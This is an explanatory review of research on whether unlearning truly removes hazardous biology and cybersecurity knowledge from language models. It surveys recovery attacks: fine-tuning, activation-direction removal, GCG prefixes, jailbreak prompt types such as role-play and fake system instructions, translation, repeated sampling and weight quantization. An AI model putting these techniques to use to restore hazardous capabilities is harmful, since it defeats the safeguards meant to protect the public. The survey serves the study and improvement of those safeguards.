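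Deeb and Roger also tested a case in which they knew the facts were hidden. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then made the model unlearn the birthdays by changing only the second half, which cut accuracy to 35%. Fine-tuning on some of the birthdays brought accuracy on the others back to 83%, so the test can detect suppression.

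The ordinary birthday experiment gave a different result. The pair had to teach the model these facts by fine-tuning before unlearning them. The attack still worked well against RMU, but after unlearning with gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the model recovered to less than 35% of the original's accuracy, which is close to guessing. An earlier version of the paper had reported successful recovery here too. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, the pair found that a few invented people shared a name but had different birthdays. Correcting this reversed the result for two of the three methods.

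The corrected result suggests that knowledge learned in a short round of fine-tuning may be easier to erase than knowledge learned in a model's original training. If so, tests that first teach a model invented facts, as TOFU does, may overstate how robustly a method would remove knowledge of hazardous biology. The evidence comes from one dataset, and Deeb and Roger leave the question to later work.

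They also point out two limits of their test. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, in which case exposing some facts would not expose the rest. The test also requires separate facts, so it does not work for a general skill such as programming. This second limit matters for hazardous knowledge because an attacker would want practical skills as well as facts.

### Ordinary biology text and the recovery rate

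In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning is harder to undo than ordinary safety training. They attacked the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released. For comparison, they trained one version with NPO plus a retain loss and another with DPO to refuse questions about hazardous topics. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology, and the three altered models scored between 27.9% and 29.9%.

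They then fine-tuned each model on ten examples from the biology retain set, which covers ordinary biology and does not overlap with the forget set. Accuracy rose to 61.6% for RMU, 52.7% for NPO and 57.0% for DPO. These figures are hard to compare directly because the models started from different levels. A recovery rate puts them on the same scale by giving the share of the lost accuracy that an attack brings back:

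$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{A_{\text{attacked}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

For RMU this is

$$\frac{61.6 - 29.9}{64.4 - 29.9} = \frac{31.7}{34.5} \approx 0.92,$$

or about 92%. The same calculation gives about 66% for NPO and 80% for DPO. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully.

Deeb and Roger use "recovery rate" differently, to mean the plain ratio of accuracies behind their 88% figure. That ratio is higher than the rate from the formula above because it also counts correct answers that the model never lost, including lucky guesses. If an attack brought the RMU model to 88% of the original's 64.4%, its accuracy would be 56.7%, but by the formula above it would have recovered only 78% of what was lost.

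Sampling error in the test scores carries over to the recovery rate. With 1,273 biology questions, chance can shift a score by nearly three points in either direction, which shifts RMU's recovery rate by about eight points. The cybersecurity results are even less certain because RMU lowered accuracy only from 42.6% to 27.7%. Łucki and colleagues focus on biology for this reason.

They also tried four other attacks, as well as fine-tuning on just five examples from the forget set. Three of the attacks do not change the weights. Logit Lens reads off the answer that the activations at a middle layer would give if the network stopped there. Orthogonalization finds the direction in which unlearning has shifted the activations and removes it while the model runs. Enhanced GCG is an improved version of the GCG search that Li and colleagues had tried. The fourth, pruning, deletes a small share of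 the weights (0.9% for RMU). The table gives accuracy in per cent; the original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology and 58.1% on MMLU.

| Attack | RMU, WMDP-Bio | RMU, MMLU | NPO, WMDP-Bio | NPO, MMLU | DPO, WMDP-Bio | DPO, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 57.1 | 29.5 | 52.1 | 27.9 | 49.7 |
| Fine-tuning, 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 58.0 | 47.4 | 53.3 | 57.3 | 51.2 |
| Orthogonalization | 64.7 | 57.3 | 45.1 | 45.6 | 50.7 | 46.7 |
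| Enhanced GCG | 53.9 | – | 46.0 | – | 49.0 | – |
| Logit Lens | 31.8 | – | 38.6 | – | 48.2 | – |
| Pruning | 54.0 | 56.5 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

Attacks that leave the weights unchanged are the most relevant to whether fine-tuning teaches the knowledge anew, because they involve no further training. Orthogonalization restored the RMU model to its original accuracy. The attackers found the right direction using the original model, which a real attacker might not have. Using only the unlearned model, they still reached 54.6% accuracy, a recovery rate of 72%.

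A linear probe's failure to find knowledge in a model's activations is poor evidence that the knowledge was erased. Li and colleagues had cited such a failure as evidence that RMU does not merely hide knowledge. Logit Lens, which also reads activations, found almost nothing in the RMU model either, but other attacks recovered most or all of the lost accuracy from the same model.

Fine-tuning reversed RMU more easily than DPO, the refusal training RMU was supposed to improve on. NPO was the hardest to reverse, though it had also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points. This ranking is less certain than the finding that all three methods can fail. Łucki and colleagues trained the NPO and DPO models themselves after a limited search for good settings. They also attacked those two models by fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, but used ordinary text for the RMU model.

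### Comparing with a model that never had the knowledge

The most direct control is to retrain a model without the forget set and give it the same fine-tuning as the unlearned model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), which traces much of the relearning from harmless text to shared syntax, explains that such text would ideally not bring the forgotten content back in the retrained model. Deeb and Roger ran a similar check with their dataset of birthdays. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and fine-tuned it on some of them. Its accuracy on the held-out people reached at most 31.2%. That is a little above the 25% expected from guessing, but it is the best of several runs, and the margin of error is about 5.5 points.

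Even fine-tuning on the forget set becomes informative with a comparison model, because the researcher can measure how quickly each model learns. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a model unlearned with RMU to a model whose training data had never included the unwanted material. Both were fine-tuned on a mixture of forget and retain text until they could predict the forget text as well as a model trained on everything. The RMU model relearned the forget text much faster, reaching that level within 50 steps and about 13 million tokens of forget text, while the other model needed 350 steps and about 92 million tokens.

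A retrained model may also regain some of what it was never taught, by working it out from related knowledge. Image classifiers are an example: in *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), models retrained without one class of pictures reached 12% to 54% accuracy on that class under attack. A fair score should therefore subtract whatever the retrained model gains. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) does this for knowledge graph embeddings, which are models that store facts as links between entities. If *S* is a model's score on the deleted facts, leakage is

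$$\text{leakage} = (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}})_{\text{unlearned}} - (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}})_{\text{retrained}}.$$

If the unlearned model gains 20 points from the fine-tuning and the retrained model gains 5, the leakage is 15 points. Dividing the leakage by the difference between the original and retrained models' scores expresses it as a share of the knowledge that unlearning should have erased. Zero leakage means the unlearned model learns the facts no faster than a model that never saw them. The recovery rates for WMDP do not include this correction, because WMDP has no retrained model.

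A comparison model can matter even when the facts look independent. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented people significantly raised accuracy on questions about others, although each question concerned a different person. The models may have picked up on how the test was written, such as a difference in style between right and wrong options. Without a comparison model, a researcher could mistake that for recovered knowledge.

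### Checking general ability and written answers

A rise in WMDP accuracy can also mean that fine-tuning has repaired a damaged model. Researchers usually check for this by testing general ability before and after the attack. If MMLU scores stay level while WMDP scores rise, general repair is an unlikely explanation.

A replication posted to an online forum in August 2026 shows how much this check can change the conclusion. Its author took six existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned on biology by a different method, and fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology.

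| Method | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | Recovery rate | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 92% | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 61% | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 48% | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 37% | 54.7 | 57.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 | 54.1 | 59% | 24.9 | 54.7 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 14% | 47.3 | 41.1 |

ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU are variants of RMU and NPO, and IDK-AP teaches the model to reply that it does not know. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems alone, the RMU model recovered 92% of its lost accuracy, while its MMLU score fell slightly. This is strong evidence that the biology knowledge was still in its weights. The gradient difference model recovered 59%, but its MMLU score also rose from chance level to 54.7%. Unlearning had broken this model's general abilities, so its recovery rate does not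 show how well the method had hidden biology in particular.

Multiple-choice tests can also give credit to a model that could not write a coherent sentence about the correct option, because researchers usually count whichever of the four options the model gives the highest probability. The forum study's author therefore also read the models' written answers, mostly after an attack that removes a direction from the activations, much like orthogonalization. Among the questions that the RMU model newly got right, only 40% of the written answers contained reasoning that supported the correct option. Another 23% picked the correct option without supporting it, and 37% were contradictory or incoherent.

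Unlearning had evidently damaged the RMU model's reasoning about biology, and the attack had not repaired it, so some of that incoherence is not a sign of false recovery. On questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after the attack, 37% of the answers were also contradictory, compared with about 7% for the original model. But 23% of the newly correct answers lacked support for the chosen option, while none of the answers that were correct both times did, so part of the rise in accuracy probably came from the test format. The samples were small. An even smaller check after the mathematics fine-tuning found a similar pattern, and the two NPO models wrote incoherent text despite their higher scores.

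Hu and colleagues had already found a gap of this kind with RMU. Fine-tuning on public background text raised their RMU model's multiple-choice score from 30.9% to 48.1%, against 51.8% for the original model, a recovery rate of 83%. The score for its written answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24 out of 10, against 5.92 for the original, a recovery rate of 9%. Most of those answers just repeated the same token.

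They then tried clearing the RMU-corrupted layer before fine-tuning. The score for written answers rose to 4.84, a recovery rate of 73%, although multiple-choice accuracy reached only 40.3%. So the poor written answers after the first attack did not mean the knowledge was gone. You can learn a lot about whether RMU erases knowledge from multiple-choice accuracy alone, but to know how much help an attacker would get, you also have to read the written answers.

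### Later tests

The studies by Hu, Deeb and Roger, and Łucki first appeared in 2024 and mostly used models with eight billion weights or fewer. Later work has extended them to other models and methods. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) compared the changes that 12 unlearning methods make inside a model and found that methods that seem equally effective can change it in very different ways. They sort these changes into four classes. One class, "globally destructive", covers updates that affect general text about as much as the text the developer wanted the model to forget.

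General damage of this kind may explain why the method proposed in *DurableUn* (2026) appeared to resist relearning. The paper tests fine-tuning on 200 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and replies. After 50 steps, accuracy on the forget set rose from 3% to 44% for gradient ascent, from 4% to 11% for SCRUB and from 1% to 22% for SalUn, but fell from 4% to zero for the paper's own method. With the same settings, however, that method had also left accuracy on the retain set at only 4.5%, so the model had lost nearly everything it was supposed to keep.

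*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that models unlearned with its method, JensUn++, did not regain the forgotten knowledge when trained further on the retain set. That is an improvement on RMU, an older method, because training on ten retain-set examples was enough to undo most of RMU's effect. The result does not rule out recovery through training on related text or part of the forget set, which are stronger attacks. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) retested existing methods on WMDP and the historical dates and found that fine-tuning still easily reversed them.

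## Testing recovery with prompts and compressed copies

A developer who keeps the weights private and makes unlearning the last step can reasonably set aside relearning attacks, but not attacks by users who only type questions. Recovery by prompting therefore counts against RMU even under the narrow threat model that Li and colleagues chose. Compression is harder to classify as inside or outside the threat model, because companies and hobbyists routinely shrink models to run them more cheaply, without training them further and usually without considering unlearning.

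### An automated attacker and two invented authors

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested recovery by prompting on TOFU's fictitious authors. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 authors and then applied six unlearning methods. Two of them leave the weights alone: ICUL adds examples with wrong answers to the prompt, and SPUL adds learned vectors to the input. The other four, RMU, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO, fine-tune the model. SimNPO is a simplified NPO, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers.

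Forget quality, the standard measure here, comes from TOFU's statistical comparison of the unlearned model with one that never saw the forgotten authors. A score near 1 means the test found no difference between the two. With two authors to forget (40 questions), SimNPO scored 0.999, NPO and AltPO 0.919, and RMU 0.765. ICUL and SPUL scored 0.405 and 0.266, and both fell below 0.01 when the forget set grew to 20 authors, so the team attacked only the other four methods, which use fine-tuning.

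A second language model, which had not seen the authors, wrote eight kinds of prompt for each question and revised the ones that failed. A third model compared each response with the reference answer and gave it a leakage score from 0 to 1. Gupta and colleagues counted anything above 0.2 as a successful attack. The table gives the percentage of successes:

| Kind of prompt | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
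|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text completion | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
| Role-play | 75.0 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| Appeal to authority | 82.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Fake system instruction | 87.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Direct question | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Hypothetical | 80.0 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| Multiple choice | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
| Structured reasoning | 60.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
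| Average | 72.8 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 84.3 |

The same attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time on the model before unlearning. By this measure, unlearning had achieved very little, even where forget quality was almost perfect. The questions that leaked most also differed between methods. The correlation between any two methods' leakage scores was at most 0.29, so testing one method is a poor way to find another's weak points.

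Some of these successes are probably not recovered knowledge. When one of the researchers checked ten responses without seeing the judge's scores, the two agreed on only seven. After SimNPO, for example, the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, and the judge scored the answer 0.739, although they were a florist and a game developer. Other answers are easy to guess. The paper's main example of a leak is that a writer named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model that had never seen these authors would also guess some answers correctly, but the team does not report an attack score for such a model.

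Guessing can't explain everything, though. After NPO, the model reproduced, almost word for word, the whole reference answer on how the professions of another author's parents had shaped his style, so at least some of the text had clearly stayed in the weights.

It is also unclear how much the attacks contributed. The direct prompts do little more than ask the question and request a full factual answer, yet they succeeded about 80% of the time. Forget quality compares the probabilities a model assigns to true and false answers, while the attack score is based on what the model writes. Part of the gap between a forget quality of 0.999 and an attack score of 74.7% may therefore come from the change of measure, and would appear with ordinary questions too.

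Translation gave very different results. The team translated the questions into seven languages, without any attack, and found leaks in 33 of 1,116 responses, or 2.95%. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, between 2.5% and 5% in French, 2.5% in Chinese, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. For this test, the team counted a response as a leak if it shared enough wording with the reference answer. If the references were in English, a correct answer in Arabic would share almost none. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that the model does not leak the knowledge in other languages, and is not comparable with the attack results.

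### Rewording questions about hazardous subjects

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested models unlearned with RMU and with LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, using simple prompts that require only black-box access. In some prompts, they put five answered questions on another subject, such as law, before the real question. In others, they rewrote the question as a poem, removed its technical terms or translated it.

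The pair report increases in accuracy of up to 1,750%, which sounds decisive. That figure comes from a Llama model whose accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below the 25% that guessing would give. An unlearned model can score below chance because it often replies with something other than one of the four letters, and Doshi and Stickland count that as wrong. Accuracy is then a product of two numbers:

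$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of questions answered} \times \text{accuracy when answered}.$$

A prompt can raise the first number without bringing back any knowledge. Doshi and Stickland report the accuracy and the accuracy when answered, and dividing one by the other gives the share answered. Two of their WMDP biology results, in per cent, show why this matters:

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Share answered | Accuracy when answered |
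|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU, plain question | 3.0 | 5 | 59.4 |
| Llama, LLMU, translated into Hindi | 37.4 | 77 | 48.6 |
| Zephyr, RMU, plain question | 14.6 | 37 | 39.1 |
| Zephyr, RMU, after five law questions | 27.4 | 78 | 35.0 |

After LLMU, the translated questions elicited real knowledge, since the model answered most of them and got nearly half of those right. After RMU, the law questions only got the model to reply with a letter, and its accuracy on the questions it answered fell slightly.

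None of the prompts tested recovered meaningful biology or cybersecurity knowledge from the Llama model unlearned with RMU. But when Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned the model on general web text, its biology accuracy rose to 72.0%, compared with 71.0% before unlearning. Every prompt in a test can therefore fail to recover knowledge that the model still has.

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP biology. To address the format problem, it scored each model both by the letter the model wrote and by which of the four answer letters had the highest token score. The second approach yields an answer even if the model writes gibberish.

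Measured by token scores, rewording the questions barely affected the Zephyr model unlearned with RMU. Accuracy rose from 30.7% on the plain questions to at most 34.2% on any reworded set, recovering about 10% of the accuracy lost from the original model's 66.5%. Even that may overstate the recovery, since the best result from about 20 prompts will partly reflect luck. When the model failed to write a letter, the option it scored highest was right only 25% of the time, so bad formatting was not masking knowledge of the answers.

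ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) did much worse. Putting irrelevant Hindi text before each question raised the ELM model's accuracy from about 30% to 57.3%, a recovery rate of about 75%. Linear probes could then extract the answers from the model's activations, which they had mostly failed to do before. The Hindi text contains no biology, so the answers must have come from the weights. Jang and colleagues saw a similar effect in ELM versions of Mistral and Llama.

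The other seven methods held up fairly well, including RMU and TAR, which was built to withstand fine-tuning. In four of the seven, including TAR, the model had also lost general ability, so some of the resistance may come from that damage. These tests used prompts that a person could write. Łucki and colleagues instead computed prefixes, which worked much better against RMU. An attacker needs the weights to compute such a prefix, so that attack falls outside the narrowest threat model, although Li and colleagues had themselves tested RMU against an attack of the same type.

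### Why the results disagree

RMU leaked more than any other method in the 2026 experiment on invented authors, but it was among the most robust in the 2025 tests. Both results can be correct because the two teams tested different knowledge in different ways.

On WMDP, RMU only has to distinguish hazardous subjects from ordinary ones. A question about a virus is still about a virus when rewritten as a poem, which probably explains why rewording has so little effect. The distinction is much harder on TOFU, because the forgotten authors' biographies differ from those the model should remember only in names and details, not in style or subject matter. RMU's forget quality of 0.765 suggests that it had not fully suppressed the forgotten authors even before the attack.

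Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that most unlearning methods remove isolated facts, and that a model may still be able to infer a removed fact from related ones. A fact about virology has many more related facts than a birth date invented for a benchmark.

Jang and colleagues also scored answers differently, requiring the right option out of four, while Gupta and colleagues accepted a partial match in free text. Gupta and colleagues' attacker had a model that rewrote failed prompts, whereas Jang and colleagues fixed their prompts in advance. Because the knowledge, scoring, attacker and model size all differed, comparing the two papers can't show how much each contributed to the difference in results.

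Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that simple, benign changes to existing benchmarks can alter the results, and argue in *Position* that these benchmarks give too optimistic a view of unlearning. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) scores RMU, ELM and three other methods by whichever jailbreak works best against each. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do than averaging over prompts, because the attacker needs only one prompt that works.

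Repetition can also help an attacker. Benchmarks usually have the model pick the most likely token at every step, so it gives the same answer each time. Chatbots normally sample from the likely tokens, so their answers vary. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, in *Leak@k*, found that sampling brings sensitive information back under almost all existing methods. Suppose that the right answer appears with probability *p* in each independent response. The chance of seeing it at least once in *k* responses is

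$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If *p* is 2%, one response probably won't include the answer, but there is about a 64% chance that at least one of 50 responses will. Any user can generate that many by regenerating the reply, so this method belongs in every threat model that includes users. The user still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which is easy for a password they can try out but hard for a step in a laboratory procedure.

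### How rounding undoes unlearning

Quantization means storing a model's weights at lower precision. Developers usually keep each weight in 16 bits, so a model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. But 4 bits can represent only 16 values, so the software has to round every weight to the nearest one.

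Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this rounding can bring back what a model has unlearned. For a group of weights and a precision of *N* bits, the rounded value of a weight *w* is

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where Δ is the distance between neighbouring values. In their illustration the largest weight in the group is 200, which makes Δ equal to 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits.

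Suppose unlearning moves one of these weights from 30 to 33. At 4 bits, both values round to 25, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so most of the change survives. A small change can survive at 4 bits if the weight lies near a rounding boundary, as when 37 becomes 38, but a change of 3 crosses a boundary for only about 12% of evenly spread weights. The rest round to the same values they would have had without unlearning.

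Developers keep unlearning's changes to the weights small so that the model stays useful. They add a retain loss and use a low learning rate, which makes each training step move the weights less. Zhang and colleagues note that common unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, while Llama 3 8B was trained at rates up to 0.0003.

They tested six methods based on gradient ascent and NPO, using two collections: BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Across the methods that include some protection for retained knowledge, the unlearned models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. The table shows results for the Harry Potter books, where the score is the overlap, from 0 to 100, between a model's continuation of a passage and the real text:

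| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

This is unusually clear evidence of suppression, because rounding to the nearest value uses no text and so cannot teach a model anything about Harry Potter, and because the retrained model's score did not rise. Two quantization methods that use general text to adjust the rounding gave similar results on the news articles.

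Zhang and colleagues also tried RMU on the books. After quantization, the overlap rose from 14.2 to 50.5, but the score for retained knowledge also rose, from zero to 41.8. RMU had damaged their model so badly that it couldn't answer questions about anything related to the books, and quantization reversed this damage along with the forgetting. Quantization can therefore undo RMU's changes, but this result is weaker evidence about a carefully tuned RMU model such as the one Li and colleagues released.

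### Later tests of compressed models

The effect is not universal. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, made 150 unlearned versions of a model with one billion weights, using eight methods on TOFU. They measured how stable a score *m* is when 4-bit quantization changes it to *m*′:

$$1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}.$$

A value of 1 means no change. Models that kept most of their usefulness and passed as unlearned averaged between 0.85 and 0.98 on four measures of memorised content. Zhang and colleagues' averages of 21% and 83% would give about 0.40. The smaller model, the different data or larger weight changes during unlearning might explain the difference, and a few models could recover a great deal without changing the average much. Still, it would be wrong to assume that every unlearned model fails at 4 bits.

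Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, report a rise from 13% to 54% on the news articles. Their scores for the existing methods are identical to Zhang and colleagues', so this isn't independent confirmation. They also propose another explanation, that training leaves the unlearned model in a narrow region of possible weights where it forgets, and even a slight shift in the weights can move it out. If they are right, rounding is harmful partly because it disturbs the weights, not only because it restores old values.

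Both teams propose ways to make the forgetting survive compression. Zhang and colleagues use a higher learning rate but update only the parts of the network most involved in the forgotten material. Wang and colleagues imitate rounding during training, on the most sensitive weights. For gradient ascent with a KL penalty on the Harry Potter books, Zhang and colleagues' method lowered the 4-bit overlap from 75.6 to 16.4, and imitated rounding alone lowered it to 6.2. However, the scores for retained knowledge were 35.5 and 32.2, about half the original model's 66.9 at full precision.

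In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) concentrate the changes in small adapter matrices, which tolerate a higher learning rate, and merge these matrices into the weights before rounding. On the books, with NPO and retain training, this raised the 4-bit model's score for retained knowledge from 50.2 to 58.1. Two newer methods also seem to withstand rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its unlearned model's overlap with the news articles rose only from 1.1 to 5.8 after 4-bit rounding, and *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits, including on WMDP.

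When the provider of a private model serves a compressed version, the narrow threat model covers quantization, because the user does nothing unusual. The provider can prevent the problem by testing the version it serves. Testing only the full-precision model is not enough, because its weights are different.

People who download an open-weight model often compress it themselves. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* calls quantization, a form of compression, one of the easiest attacks on unlearning because it needs no special prompts or further training. It may not even be a deliberate attack, since someone who only wants to run a chatbot on a laptop could restore the unlearned knowledge without knowing that anyone had removed it. Li and colleagues said that unlearning makes open models harder to misuse "out of the box", and most people would consider using a compressed copy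 to be ordinary use. A developer who makes that claim should either test common compressed formats or state that the claim covers only the original file.

### Knowledge that arrives in the prompt

So far, the recovered knowledge has come from the weights. But a language model can also use information in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, a user can paste in the rules of a card game that the model has never learned and ask for advice on the next move.

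In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) use the word "ununlearning" for putting removed knowledge back through the prompt, so that the model behaves as if it had never forgotten it. Exact unlearning doesn't prevent this, because even a model retrained without the forget set can use information in its prompt. They conclude that a provider who wants to prevent impermissible uses also has to filter content while the model is running.

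Search has the same effect with less work for the user. A model with web access can look up a fact that developers removed from its weights and then reason with it. Both routes need only black-box access, so any threat model that includes ordinary users must include them. They are compatible with a claim of erasure, which concerns only what the weights contain. But they count against the argument that a jailbreak is useless to an attacker once the model has lost the knowledge, because the jailbroken model may still help the attacker understand, combine and apply what is in a document.

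Erasure can still make misuse harder, because an attacker has to know which documents to look for, obtain them and notice any errors in them. A beginner may be unable to do any of this, and some practical knowledge may not be written down anywhere accessible. Erasure therefore helps most with information that is hard to find and against attackers who know little, and it helps less as models get better at searching.

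RMU might work better than true erasure when the prompt contains hazardous text. A model that never learned virology would process a pasted virology paper normally, while RMU distorts the activations for hazardous text from any source. If this works in practice, it would be a reason to value suppression in its own right, although it would also hinder a legitimate user who asks for a summary of the paper.

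WMDP does not measure any of this, since models answer its questions without documents or search tools. To support a claim about misuse, a developer would have to give the original and the unlearned model the same documents and tools, and measure how much less a user can do with the unlearned one.

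## Finding out why the knowledge comes back

Fine-tuning, rewritten prompts and rounding the weights can all bring back knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove, but these attacks don't show what had been blocking it. To find out, researchers compare the internals of the unlearned model with those of the original and look for a small change that might stop the unlearned model from answering. They then undo only that change and test the model again. If the answers return and the repair is too simple to contain them, the knowledge was still in the weights. If the answers don't return, the result is less certain, because the researchers may have undone the wrong change.

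### Removing the distortion that RMU adds

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, made a repair of this kind after a few days' work. They compared Zephyr-7B with the RMU version that Li and colleagues released. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. On hazardous prompts, the two models' residual streams began to differ sharply at the input to layer 8, where the RMU model's vector became much longer. RMU's training should produce this, since it pushes the output of layer 7 towards a long random vector.

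The pair estimated the direction of this distortion by running both models on a set of hazardous prompts and subtracting one model's average activations from the other's. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a vector **û**. They then removed that direction from the RMU model's activations **h** as it ran:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\hat{\mathbf{u}} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}.$$

The dot product measures how far **h** points along **û**, and the subtraction leaves the rest of **h** unchanged. RMU had produced one such direction for biology and another for cybersecurity, so both were removed at once.

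Before the repair, the RMU model answered hazardous questions with blank lines and fragments. Afterwards it wrote sensible sentences and regained about 71% of its lost accuracy on WMDP biology and 45% on cybersecurity. Arditi and Chughtai needed the original model, which can answer the questions, to find the two directions. But the repair subtracts the same two directions on every question, so it can't supply information about which of the four options is right. That information must have come from the RMU model's own weights.

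The pair attribute the accuracy that did not return to a deeper kind of unlearning. When asked about drug resistance in influenza, for instance, the original model named a mutation, while the repaired model wrote fluently that none was known. They suggest that RMU changes what certain neurons write to the residual stream but not what makes them fire. Neurons that once contributed hazardous knowledge might now write the distortion instead, so removing the distortion would not restore their old contribution. Their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

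Erasure is unlikely to explain the remaining gap in biology, because Łucki and colleagues later restored the same model to its original accuracy with a similar edit. Most of the missing 29% was probably still in the weights, but the simpler repair did not recover it. The cybersecurity figure is less certain, because RMU had lowered that score much less.

A model can also suppress knowledge by refusing, that is, by recognising a harmful request and declining to answer. Nathaniel Li had wondered in his reply to the post whether RMU was closer to this. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* (2026), the forum study that restored biology knowledge with mathematics problems, tested six unlearned models for refusal. Only ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU, had a direction in its activations that clearly controlled refusal, and removing that direction cut its refusals from 98% to zero. The other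 five models may still be suppressing knowledge, but this test found no sign that they do it by refusing.

### Distortion by topic and blocking near the output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, made a broader comparison as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They took publicly available models that other researchers had unlearned on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and compared individual neurons with their counterparts in the original model. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it fires, so they could study what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. They conclude that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

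In *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* ("Anthropic exposes AI's fake forgetting"), the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, 2026) reports the results of two tests that Shone and Dunlap ran on 23 unlearned models. In the usual test, the model picks a letter from A to D, and some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. In the other, the pair removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

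Retained knowledge is a more likely explanation than differences in wording between right and wrong answers. Those differences could account for some of the result, but wording alone would have to be a very strong clue to put the right answer first on most questions.

This result seems to conflict with that of Jang and colleagues, who found that the format of unlearned models' answers was generally not hiding knowledge, but the two teams measured different things. Jang and colleagues compared what a model wrote with the scores it gave to the four answer letters. A method that stops a model from connecting an answer to its letter would lower both measures but could leave the ranking of the full answers almost unchanged. The subjects and many of the models also differed.

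According to ifeng, Shone and Dunlap found two main patterns inside the models. In the first, text about cybersecurity disrupts the model's internal processing, while other text does not. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. The methods that looked most successful on the letter test worked this way.

The disruption shifts the model's activations in a common direction, much as Arditi and Chughtai had found for RMU. Shone and Dunlap removed that direction from models unlearned with K-FADE and with CUT, the predecessor of RMU. This raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Before the removal, these models would not have counted among the 14 that still ranked the correct answer first on most questions. So at least some of the other nine models probably retained hidden knowledge too.

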